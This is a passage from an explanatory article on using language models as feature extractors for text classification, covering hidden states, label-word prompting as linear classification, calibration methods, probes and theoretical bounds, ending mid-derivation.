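# Language models as feature extractors for classification

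## What does it mean to use a language model as a feature extractor?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative reviews. To use a language model as a feature extractor, a developer runs each text through the model, keeps some of the numbers that the model computes on the way to its prediction, and fits a small classifier to those numbers. The model itself stays as it was. (A feature, in machine learning, is any measured property of an input that a classifier treats as evidence.)

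The technique is common and fairly uncontroversial. The feature extraction view is the broader claim that most classification with language models amounts to this procedure, including some methods that go by other names, and that the model therefore already contains most of what a task needs.

### From a review to a prediction

In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a short movie review of 66 words and punctuation marks. The reviewer calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then asks why the film was so enjoyable and praises the cast and the music. The review is positive, but someone who stopped after two sentences would guess it was negative.

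A language model first cuts the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each vector is a list of d numbers, and d is the same throughout the model. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, d is 16,384. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 126 of them in that model. Each layer adds to every token's vector twice. An attention step adds a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, and a feedforward step adds the output of a small network that works on one token at a time.

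A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. If each word and punctuation mark of the review is one token, Llama 3.1 405B computes 66 × 126 hidden states for it, which together contain about 136 million numbers. Anyone extracting features has to choose which of these to use.

The usual choice is the hidden state of the last token. In a decoder-only model, the kind behind most chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states in the second sentence can't reflect the praise that follows. Only the last token's state can draw on the whole review, which is why Raschka, who writes tutorials on building language models, calls it a natural choice. It is still imperfect, because, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out, training shapes this state to predict the next token and does nothing to make it a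 summary of the text. The common alternative is pooling, which combines the hidden states of many tokens into one vector, for example by averaging them.

Prediction takes one more step. The model has a fixed vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. Write $h$ for the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, the score of each candidate is a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

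$$s_v = u_v \cdot h, \qquad P(v) = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{s_{v'}}}$$

A developer who wants text samples a token from these probabilities. A developer who wants features stops one step earlier and keeps $h$.

### A linear classifier on the hidden state

A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a threshold. The standard example is logistic regression, which also gives a probability. For features $x$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$,

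$$P(\text{positive} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and the answer is "positive" when the probability exceeds one half.

People used to design the features by hand. For the review above, Jurafsky and Martin use six features: the number of positive words (3), the number of negative words (2), whether "no" occurs (1), the number of first- and second-person pronouns (3), whether there is an exclamation mark (0), and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19). With weights of 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7 and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 0.833 and the probability of a positive review is 0.70.

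Feature extraction uses the same formula but replaces the six counts with $h$. For Llama 3.1 405B, the classifier has 16,384 weights and one constant, while the model has 405 billion parameters. With more than two classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, and softmax replaces $\sigma$. Fitting the classifier means adjusting its weights until it gives high probability to the correct labels of a set of training reviews.

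Accuracy on those same reviews is a poor measure of how well the classifier predicts new ones. When there are fewer training examples than features, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set, make choices such as which layer to use on a development set, and measure accuracy once on held-out test data used for neither. A property is linearly decodable from the hidden states if a linear classifier can predict it on held-out examples.

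### Prompts, heads and fine-tuning

A language model uses the hidden state $h$ at the end of a bare review to predict the text that follows, which might be another sentence or another review. There are three main ways to turn such a model into a classifier.

Prompting classifies a text by changing what the model reads. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) show how to classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" by putting it inside a longer string that introduces the sentiment and ends with "is:", then checking which word the model makes likely. Words such as "positive" and "negative", whose next-token scores stand for the classes, are called label words. Zero-shot prompts contain no solved examples, few-shot prompts contain a few, and neither method involves training. The scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*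 (2026) reports that on movie reviews a base Llama model gave "positive" a score of about 0.02 with a minimal prompt and 0.30 with one that included an instruction. A label word's score is a dot product with $h$, so prompting looks a lot like using a linear classifier whose weights came with the model.

A head is a small classifier that a developer trains on the hidden states of a frozen model, one whose weights do not change during this training. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) is typical of current practice. It takes the last layer's states, either averaged over the prompt or from the final token alone, and trains a linear layer or a two-layer network on them. The model computes these states anyway while it processes the prompt, so the only extra computation at run time is one pass through the head. A developer can also fit a head without training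 it gradually. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) solves for every head exactly, with methods such as ridge regression, on top of a frozen masked language model (one that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text).

Fine-tuning also adjusts the model's own weights, usually together with a new head on the last token, so that the hidden states suit the task better. Some methods train fewer parameters. Raschka trains only the head, the last layer and the final normalisation step. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + AB$. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows and a correction of rank 8, LoRA learns about 262,000 numbers instead of 268 million.

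| Method | What training changes | What stays fixed | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot or few-shot prompting | Nothing | The whole model | Scores of label words, or generated text |
| Soft prompt | A few artificial input vectors | The whole model | Scores of label words |
| Head on a frozen model | The head | The whole model | The head |
| LoRA | Low-rank corrections, usually with a head | The original weight matrices | The head or label words |
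| Full fine-tuning | Every weight, usually with a head | Nothing | The head or label words |

Soft prompts are a borderline case. *When Prompts Interact* (2026) freezes GPT-2, including its output layer, and trains only a handful of vectors placed before the text, with two label words as the classes. These vectors change the model's hidden states because they are part of its input. An ordinary written prompt does the same, and one can also train a head on the hidden states that a prompt produces. So even when the model's weights are frozen, the features can still depend on how the prompt was chosen.

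Once the input is also fixed, a frozen model gives the same hidden state for the same text every time. A developer can therefore compute the states once, store them, and try any number of heads on them for any number of tasks. Developers who fine-tune give up this convenience in the hope of better accuracy. Many teams try both approaches. For example, *Unibuc* (2026), an entry in a contest on detecting machine-written text, fits four kinds of classifier to frozen states from Qwen3-0.6B and combines their votes. It also fine-tunes models of up to 8 billion parameters with a head on the last token.

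### Heads and probes

Researchers also use language models as feature extractors to study what the models have learned. They train a classifier, called a probe, on a model's hidden states to find out what those states encode. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a map from a model's representation of a text at some layer to a property of interest. The property may be unrelated to the task the model was trained for, as when a probe is trained to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of a sentiment classifier. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure.

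A head and a probe for the same property may be identical, down to the last weight, but people use their results differently. Someone building a spam filter wants accuracy and will gladly combine the votes of four classifiers to get it. Someone probing a model wants to learn about the model, so extra power in the classifier is a problem. A powerful probe can learn the task from its own labels and then reveal little about the model. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken a good probe score to mean several different things, often without defining them. A head's accuracy is open to the same doubt when someone offers it as proof of what information the model encodes.

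### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the feature extraction view is that fixed features are enough for good accuracy. Test scores can show whether this is true for a given task. On IMDb movie reviews, for example, *Sparsify-then-Classify* (Liu, Jiao and Anderson, 2023) reports 94.92% accuracy with a frozen GPT2-XL, against 93.11% for the same model after full fine-tuning.

On the strong view, the model already contains the task knowledge and the head only reads it out. If this is right, training on plain text has already produced the distinction the classifier needs, and the labelled examples are used to locate it. In sentiment classification, for example, the head learns from them where positive reviews lie in the space of hidden states, but almost nothing about what makes a review positive.

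The weak form can be true when the strong form is false. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, cite a linear classifier that reached 95.64% accuracy on Yelp reviews using only counts of the 500,000 most frequent word sequences. These counts are very good fixed features, but a count of the word "bland" contains no knowledge that bland food is bad. The classifier learned that entirely from the dataset's roughly 598,000 labels.

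For the strong form to hold, the hidden states must do more than contain information about the label. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory by which a quantity computed from an input can't carry more information about the answer than the input did. The review itself therefore already contains everything the hidden state could reveal about its sentiment, but the layers can put that information in a more convenient form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of an image file, of which a person can easily use only the photograph. The strong form is a claim about this convenience. If it is true, a simple head should need few labels, and the same head should do much worse on a randomly initialised model, which has the same architecture but no training.

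### Early history

The idea is older than large language models, and its first successes were in image recognition. The results here date from 2013 to 2018 and don't show what current models can do. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, reused the internal activations of a network trained to recognise objects for other tasks, such as recognising scenes. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested the idea more broadly by training a linear classifier for each new task on a vector of 4,096 numbers from a public network called OverFeat. This scored 73.9 in mean average precision on a standard object benchmark, compared with 71.1 for the best earlier system they list. On indoor scenes and bird species, the plain version lost to specialised systems and won only after the team added cropped and rotated copies of the training images. They also expected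 that tuning the features to each task would help further, so they defend only the weak form of the idea.

Belinkov traces probing in language research to two 2015 studies of word vectors. Alain and Bengio proposed the linear probe for image networks a year later. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they tested. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, passing the images through the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score is not by itself evidence that a network has learned something.

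The best early case for the strong form is the "sentiment neuron" of 2017. Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, then fitted logistic regression to its final state. With about a dozen labelled sentences, this matched earlier systems trained on a full dataset of movie-review sentences. Much of the signal was in a single unit. A threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30% of IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. It is hard to see how fitting one threshold could have achieved this unless the unit already tracked sentiment. The features had limits. On Yelp, increasing the labelled data ten-thousandfold raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and the final 95.22% was just below the accuracy achieved with word-sequence counts.

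ELMo brought the approach into mainstream language processing. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, froze a two-layer language model that runs over the text in both directions and gave each task a learned mixture of its layers,

$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_j s_j h_{k,j}$$

where $h_{k,j}$ is the hidden state of token $k$ at layer $j$, the weights $s_j$ add up to one, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. Adding these vectors to existing systems improved all six tasks in the study. On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 81.1 to 85.8. But the mixture fed into a full task-specific network, a long way from a small head, and in most cases the team had first trained the language model further on text from the task's domain.

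In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described the feature-based approach and fine-tuning as the two existing strategies for using a pretrained language model. They compared the two on one task, which was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Fine-tuning the smaller of their two models gave an F1 score of 96.4 on development data. Frozen features from its last four layers gave 96.1, and the last layer alone gave 94.9. The gap of 0.3 became a well-known argument for fixed features, but the classifier on top was a two-layer recurrent network, which can learn a good deal by itself. They were more cautious about whole sentences, and wrote in a footnote that the vector BERT uses to represent a sentence is not a meaningful representation without fine-tuning.

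## Is asking the model for a label already a linear classification of its hidden state?

It is, as long as the label is a single token and the developer compares the scores of the label words. Suppose a prompt contains a review and ends with "Sentiment:", and the developer takes whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher next-token score. Each score is the dot product of the last hidden state $h$ with that word's unembedding vector. "Positive" therefore wins when

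$$u_{\text{pos}} \cdot h > u_{\text{neg}} \cdot h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h \cdot (u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}) > 0$$

The answer is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. Call this sum the margin, $m$. Softmax changes nothing, because it divides both words' exponentials by the same total, and the total cancels when one compares them:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})} = m, \qquad \frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{pos}) + P(\text{neg})} = \sigma(m)$$

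This is logistic regression with weights $w = u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ and a constant of zero. Zero-shot prompting is thus a linear classifier whose weights come from the model's own training, before anyone has chosen a task. The identity holds only for the vector that the model multiplies by its unembedding vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about a related formulation, which covers only the last layer's state immediately before that multiplication.

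### What a prompt changes and what a head changes

A trained head replaces the weights applied to $h$ without changing $h$ itself, while a prompt changes $h$. The weights stay fixed under prompting, so when an added instruction raises the score of "positive", as it did for the Llama model mentioned earlier, the whole increase comes from the change in $h$.

The identity holds for every network that ends in dot products, including a randomly initialised one, so it is not evidence that the model has learned anything about sentiment. The interesting question is how well the direction $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ separates the classes compared with the other directions a linear classifier could use.

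*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the accuracy of the label words. The bound is $S^*$, the highest share of texts that any direction can put on the correct side of a boundary perpendicular to it. Accuracy reaches $S^*$ if the best direction is the same as $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ and no third word outscores both labels. Accuracy therefore depends on whether the classes are separable in the hidden states and whether the direction that separates them is aligned with the label words.

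Yang and colleagues then measured separability and alignment, mainly in Llama 2 70B, on six datasets. To estimate separability, they trained a logistic classifier on some of the hidden states and tested it on the rest. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt barely changed separability but improved alignment a good deal, which accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. So the examples mostly aligned a distinction that was already present with the label words. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) repeated the measurement on three datasets and found that separability peaks in the early to middle layers, while alignment improves only in the last ones.

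### A worked example

Take a toy model whose hidden states have two entries, with $u_{\text{pos}} = (1, 0)$ and $u_{\text{neg}} = (0, 1)$. The margin is the first entry minus the second. Two positive and two negative reviews give the following:

| True class | $h$ | Margin $m$ | $\sigma(m)$ | Distance to positive average | Distance to negative average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (3, 4) | −1 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
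| Positive | (3, 6) | −3 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Negative | (1, 4) | −3 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Negative | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The label words classify the first three reviews as negative and tie on the fourth. No rule based only on the margin can classify all four correctly, because the reviews at (3, 6) and (1, 4) have the same margin but one is positive and the other negative. If higher margins count as positive, the best threshold gets two of the four reviews right.

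Now average the hidden states of each class, which gives (3, 5) for the positive reviews and (1, 2.5) for the negative ones, and assign each review to the nearer average. All four come out right. This rule is a linear classifier too. Expanding the squared distances shows that it answers "positive" when

$$h \cdot (2,\ 2.5) > 13.375$$

where (2, 2.5) is the difference between the two averages. Of course, four reviews that also supplied the averages say nothing about accuracy on new ones. But the example shows how a model can separate two classes cleanly in its hidden states and still give the wrong labels. It also shows a limit of the theorem above, which considers only boundaries through the origin. No such boundary separates these four points, so a head with a free constant can do better than $S^*$.

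### Calibration

All four margins in the example are zero or below, so the toy model leans towards "negative" whatever it reads. Real models often lean like this. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, list the known causes: the most frequent label among the solved examples, the label closest to the end of the prompt, and label words that were common in the training text. Calibration, in this literature, means estimating the lean and correcting for it. (Elsewhere the word usually means making probabilities match observed frequencies.)

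The original method is contextual calibration, from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). It puts a meaningless text such as "N/A" where the review would go, records the probability of each label, and divides that label's later probabilities by the recorded value. If the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.2 for "positive" and 0.8 for "negative", a review with probability $p$ for "positive" is classified as positive when $p/0.2 > (1-p)/0.8$, which simplifies to $p > 0.2$.

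This correction can raise accuracy substantially. On AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, it raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% with no solved examples, and from 61.0% to 85.9% with four. On TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, accuracy without solved examples rose from 47.4% to 57.4%. GPT-3 is an old model, but a low score from prompting may still be due to a badly placed threshold, in which case it is weak evidence of how good the features are.

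Later methods estimate the lean in other ways. Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. Zhou and colleagues argue that both kinds of filler can mislead. On QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, using "N/A" for both the question and the sentence makes them match perfectly, which pushes the model towards "entailment". Their method averages the label scores over a batch of real, unlabelled texts and subtracts the average. This avoids filler, but the average also reflects the true balance of the classes, so with a batch of mostly positive reviews the method would subtract too much from the score for "positive".

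The same kind of correction can undo some effects of the prompt. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to the prompts of LLaVA, which reads both images and text, and found that the margin changed from $m$ to roughly $am + b$. Two numbers were therefore enough to roughly describe the text's effect on the answer, though the text may have changed $h$ in thousands of ways. Fitting $a$ and $b$ on some examples and inverting the formula recovered the original decisions on other examples, and to some extent on other datasets.

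### Does rescaling rotate the boundary?

Zhou and colleagues describe contextual calibration as a rotation of the decision boundary and domain-context calibration as a shift. They are right in the plane they draw, whose axes are the probabilities of the two labels, because dividing those probabilities by different numbers tilts the line on which the labels tie. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, extend the claim to the space of hidden states. They write that rescaling by factors $a_{\text{pos}}$ and $a_{\text{neg}}$ replaces the direction $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ with $a_{\text{pos}} u_{\text{pos}} - a_{\text{neg}} u_{\text{neg}}$.

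With two labels and positive factors, this is not what happens. The rescaled rule answers "positive" when

$$a_{\text{pos}}\, P(\text{pos}) > a_{\text{neg}}\, P(\text{neg}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h \cdot (u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}) > \log \frac{a_{\text{neg}}}{a_{\text{pos}}}$$

The weighted sum on the left is the same as before, and only the threshold has moved. The picture of a tilted boundary in the plane of probabilities is misleading because, when the two probabilities add up to one, every review lies on a single line segment, and the tilted boundary still cuts that segment at one point. The formula in Cho and colleagues would be correct if the factors multiplied the scores before softmax, but their definition of calibration applies softmax first.

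Subtracting constants from the two normalised probabilities also only moves the threshold. If the probabilities are instead taken over the whole vocabulary, their difference depends on how much probability goes to other words, and subtraction can bend the boundary. In the toy example, the correction with 0.2 and 0.8 moves the threshold on the margin from 0 to −1.39. The reviews at (3, 4) and (1, 1) both become positive, which is correct only for the first.

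Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, come to the same conclusion for the whole family of methods that correct for a lean towards some labels. All of them add a constant to the log-odds and leave the orientation alone. Their alternative, Supervised Calibration, also learns a slope for each class,

$$L_c = w_c\, m_c + b_c$$

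where $m_c$ is the log-odds of class $c$ against a reference class. It gets its training data by holding out some of the prompt's solved examples and asking the model to classify them with the rest as context, so it needs no labels beyond those in the prompt.

A negative slope reverses the model's answers. On SST-5, which grades movie reviews on a five-point scale, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 24% with eight solved examples. The older calibration methods reached 25%, and Supervised Calibration reached 44%. Its learned slope for "negative" against "very negative" was −0.19, so on average a higher score for "negative" was evidence against that label. Across nine datasets and three models, the method improved macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores) by 11.1 points over uncalibrated prompting and by 7.1 over Batch Calibration.

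With two classes, a slope can reverse the classifier but can't turn it. Reversing helps in the toy example, where calling a review positive when its margin is *below* −0.5 gets three out of four right, but the tie between (3, 6) and (1, 4) remains. The same limit applies to *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration* (2024), which learns a linear map and a constant for the label probabilities, if there are two labels and their probabilities add up to one. With three or more classes, separate slopes do change the boundaries' directions. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is then perpendicular to

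$$w_i (u_i - u_0) - w_j (u_j - u_0)$$

where $u_0$ belongs to the reference class. This is a real rotation, but it stays within the few dimensions that the label words span, out of the thousands available in $h$.

### Leaving the label words behind

Cho and colleagues drop the label words as classifiers altogether. Their method, Hidden Calibration, is the nearest-average rule from the worked example. It runs labelled prompts through the model, averages the last hidden states for each class, and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. They tested it on six models, from GPT2-XL to Llama 2 34B, and ten datasets, with 16 labelled examples per class. They put the improvement over the strongest baseline at about 20%, which is a relative figure. For Llama 2 7B with four solved examples in each prompt, the macro-F1 scores were as follows:

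| Method | What it reads | Average of ten datasets | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | Label words | 38.31 | 9.57 | 69.31 |
| Batch Calibration | Label words | 44.00 | 19.33 | 86.62 |
| Domain-context calibration | Label words | 41.62 | 9.49 | 91.84 |
| Nearest neighbours | Probabilities of all words | 51.41 | 66.47 | 88.18 |
| Nearest class average | Probabilities of all words | 49.80 | 60.62 | 89.55 |
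| Hidden Calibration | Last hidden state | 59.95 | 68.22 | 92.26 |

The results in the last two columns differ. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of positive and negative movie reviews, the direction between the two label words is nearly as good as one fitted to labelled data, once the threshold is set correctly. On AG News the label words do badly. Their score of 9.57 is about what a classifier gets by giving every story the same answer, since there are four topics of roughly equal size.

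I would not put all of that failure down to the label words, though.

GPT-3's corrected label words reached 85.9% accuracy on the same dataset, also with four solved examples. The two results use different models and metrics. Cho and colleagues used a bare template ("Input: …, Label: …"), so a better prompt might have closed part of the gap.

Hidden Calibration also depends more on labelled data than the older methods do. For a two-class task with Llama 2 7B, it estimates 8,192 numbers from 32 labelled prompts, while Batch Calibration sets one threshold and needs no labels. Cho and colleagues gave every method the same examples, but a method that sets only one threshold can't gain much from them. When they varied the number of examples from 1 to 128 per class on OPT-2.7B, Hidden Calibration kept improving and the label-word methods did not. It outperformed them even with one example per class,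 so finding a better direction than the label words provide doesn't take many labels.

The averages are also specific to their dataset. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* tests whether they transfer between four datasets with the same three labels (positive, neutral and negative). Between restaurant and laptop reviews, borrowed averages still beat uncalibrated prompting by 21 to 29 points, compared with 37 to 39 for a dataset's own averages. For every other pair, borrowed averages scored between 4 points below and 10 points above uncalibrated prompting. If the model had one fixed direction for sentiment, the averages should have transferred better. On a hate speech dataset where 87% of the examples belong to one class, Hidden Calibration did worse than at least one label-word method on three of the six models.

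### Classifiers on the output scores

The fifth row of the table is a control that applies the same nearest-average rule to the same labelled examples, but uses the probabilities of every word in the vocabulary instead of the hidden state. It scores about ten points lower, and Cho and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are less informative features.

The control may instead have failed because of the scale of its features, with the information still there. The model computes tens of thousands of scores from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and as long as the unembedding vectors span the whole space, one can solve for $h$ from those scores. Softmax then pushes most of the probabilities almost to zero, so the distance between two sets of probabilities depends on a few likely words.

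An experiment on a different task supports this reading. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, built a detector called MULI, which flags harmful requests to a chatbot. It reads the scores of every possible first token of the chatbot's reply and fits a logistic regression with a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero. With raw scores as features, MULI is a linear classifier on the hidden state, because for any weights $\beta_v$

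$$\sum_v \beta_v s_v = h \cdot \sum_v \beta_v u_v$$

Hu and colleagues tried several scales for the features, using Llama 2 7B and ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect detector. Raw scores gave 90.99 and log-probabilities gave 91.28. Plain probabilities gave 36.50, although the log-probabilities are just the logarithms of these same numbers.

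MULI also shows how much information a single label word leaves out. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the score of the word "Cannot" caught 8.29% of the harmful ones, compared with 42.54% for MULI and 5.25% for Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta trained for this job. MULI's training and test prompts came from the same dataset, which favours it, but a version trained on a different dataset still caught 33.43%. When trained on ten labelled prompts, only one of them harmful, MULI reached an area of 76.92.

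These scores are informative partly because safety training taught the model to refuse. The same method scored 91.43 on Llama 2 7B but 63.47 on GPT-2, which had no safety training. So the knowledge the detector uses may come partly from safety training, whereas the strong form of the feature extraction view attributes it to next-word prediction on plain text. These results don't show whether a set of indicative words can solve a task in general, or why classifiers so often beat the model's own answers.

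### Where the identity stops

The identity covers one choice between single tokens. It fails for an answer that the model gives after writing out its reasoning, as many current models do. The label's score is still a dot product with a hidden state, but that state comes after the reasoning and depends on it. If $r$ stands for a possible piece of reasoning about a text $x$,

$$P(\text{label} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{label} \mid x, r)$$

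Each term has its own hidden state, and the sum is not a linear classification of any one of them. The model has also run many more times, so it can compute things that were not linearly decodable when it finished reading the text.

Longer answers raise a similar problem even without reasoning. Hu and colleagues first tried to detect harmful prompts by sampling 100 full replies to each prompt and counting refusals. On 200 prompts, this was about as accurate as using first-token scores, at around 80%. But when they allowed only 1% false alarms, counting refusals caught no harmful prompts, because the model had refused some harmless prompts all 100 times and even the strictest threshold flagged them. At the same false alarm rate, the first-token score of the word "I", which often begins a refusal, caught 31% using only the hidden state at the start of the reply.

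Labels of several tokens break the identity too. For a label made of tokens $t_1$ and $t_2$,

$$\log P(t_1 t_2 \mid x) = \log P(t_1 \mid x) + \log P(t_2 \mid x, t_1)$$

and the two terms come from different hidden states. If each word is one token, "very positive" and "very negative" share their first token, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt gives both the same first score. The decision falls to the state after "very". When the first tokens differ, the softmax totals at the second step generally differ as well and no longer cancel. Cho and colleagues avoided all this by replacing long labels with one-token synonyms.

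Some classes have no single-word label. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that many concepts take a phrase or a paragraph to express, and that one pair of words can differ in several concepts at once. A classification head doesn't need names for its classes. From labelled examples alone, it can learn one weight vector that separates complaints that need a refund under the 2019 policy from those that don't, even though no single word in the vocabulary expresses that distinction.

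## Why would next-word prediction produce features that a linear classifier can use?

A model that predicts words well must assign different next-word probabilities after a favourable review than after a hostile one. It computes each word's score from a dot product with the hidden state $h$, so if two texts have different likely next words, their hidden states must differ in a way that a linear function can detect. Most explanations of why simple heads work start from this observation. The label-word identity also holds for untrained networks, so it can't explain why $h$ contains information about sentiment. The obvious candidate is training the model to predict words.

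This does not yet explain why a linear classifier can use the features, because the next word may reveal little about the class, real models predict imperfectly, and a class usually corresponds to many words, whose probabilities are not linear in $h$. Theorists have worked on all three problems since 2020 but have not completely solved any of them.

### Classification as sentence completion

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) begins with an ideal classifier that is given the true probability of every possible next word. To classify a movie review, it could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(". But the next word after a finished review usually starts another sentence, and a word such as "The" doesn't help classify the review. Adding "This movie is" to the end makes adjectives likely instead. The classifier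 can then give "good" a positive weight and "boring" a negative one, and add up the weighted probabilities.

Write $P^*(v \mid x)$ for the true probability that token $v$ follows text $x$, and $\beta_v$ for the weight on that token. The score is

$$g(x) = \sum_v \beta_v\, P^*(v \mid x)$$

A loss function turns the score $g(x)$ into a penalty. With the hinge loss, the penalty for a text $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ is $\max(0,\ 1 - y\,g(x))$, which is zero only when the score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

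A two-class task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if a linear classifier that uses the probabilities from a perfect next-word predictor can achieve an average loss of at most $\tau$ with no weight larger than $B$ in absolute value.

$B$ depends on how often the next word is informative. If informative words have a total probability of $\alpha$, the score can't exceed $\alpha B$. The score has to reach 1 for the loss to vanish, so $B$ must be at least $1/\alpha$. For example, if informative words get 2% of the probability after a review with no prompt, $B$ must be at least 50. If a prompt raises their share to 40%, a $B$ of 2.5 may be enough.

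### The bound and its proof

A real model's probabilities $P$ differ from the true ones. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier on the model's probabilities has an average loss of at most

$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's average next-word prediction loss (its cross-entropy) minus the lowest value any model could achieve. The last symbol, $\gamma$, measures how well the training text covers the task. Every text must be at least $\gamma$ times as likely in the training corpus as in the task, so $\gamma$ is 0.001 if movie reviews like these make up a thousandth of the corpus.

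The proof applies the weights $\beta$ that work for the true probabilities to the model's probabilities. The resulting error in the score is $e(x) = \sum_v \beta_v \left(P(v \mid x) - P^*(v \mid x)\right)$.

1. When a score changes by some amount, the hinge loss changes by at most that amount. The average loss therefore rises by at most the average size of $e(x)$, which is no more than its root mean square, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}[e(x)^2]}$.
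2. The task's texts make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the training distribution. In the worst case the model makes all its errors on them, so $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}[e(x)^2] \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e(x)^2]$.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far two distributions can differ when their Kullback–Leibler divergence is small. Here it gives $e(x)^2 \le 2B^2\, \text{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$ for each text, and the average of this divergence over the training text is exactly $\varepsilon$.

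Putting the steps together gives the square root in the bound.

Now take $B = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.001$. These values are generous. A $B$ of 1 requires every possible next word to be informative, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means that the model's perplexity is only about 1% above the best possible. The added term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.01}{0.001}} = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$$

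A classifier with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1, so the bound is useless here. To bring the added term down to 0.5, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 80 times smaller, at 0.000125. Even then the guarantee wouldn't be useful, because a classifier with a hinge loss of 0.5 can misclassify half the texts. Bringing the term down to 0.1 takes an $\varepsilon$ of 0.000005.

The added term in the example is large mostly because the second step assumes that the model might make all its mistakes on movie reviews. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version that replaces $\gamma$ with a coefficient for how the model's errors are actually distributed. If the errors on reviews are similar to the errors on other text, this coefficient is close to 1 and the added term drops to 0.14. But nobody can calculate the coefficient for a real model, because it depends on the true probabilities.

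The bound also describes only the best possible linear classifier, and a developer still has to find a good one from labelled examples. The theorem is therefore compatible with the strong form of the feature extraction view, but it doesn't show that a few labels are enough to find a good classifier.

### From word probabilities to hidden states

So far the features are the model's output probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. To get closer to $h$, Saunshi and colleagues consider the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's predictions:

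$$\bar{u}(x) = \sum_v P(v \mid x)\, u_v$$

This vector has as many entries as $h$. It appears in the theory because of what training does. For one text, the model's expected loss as a function of $h$ is

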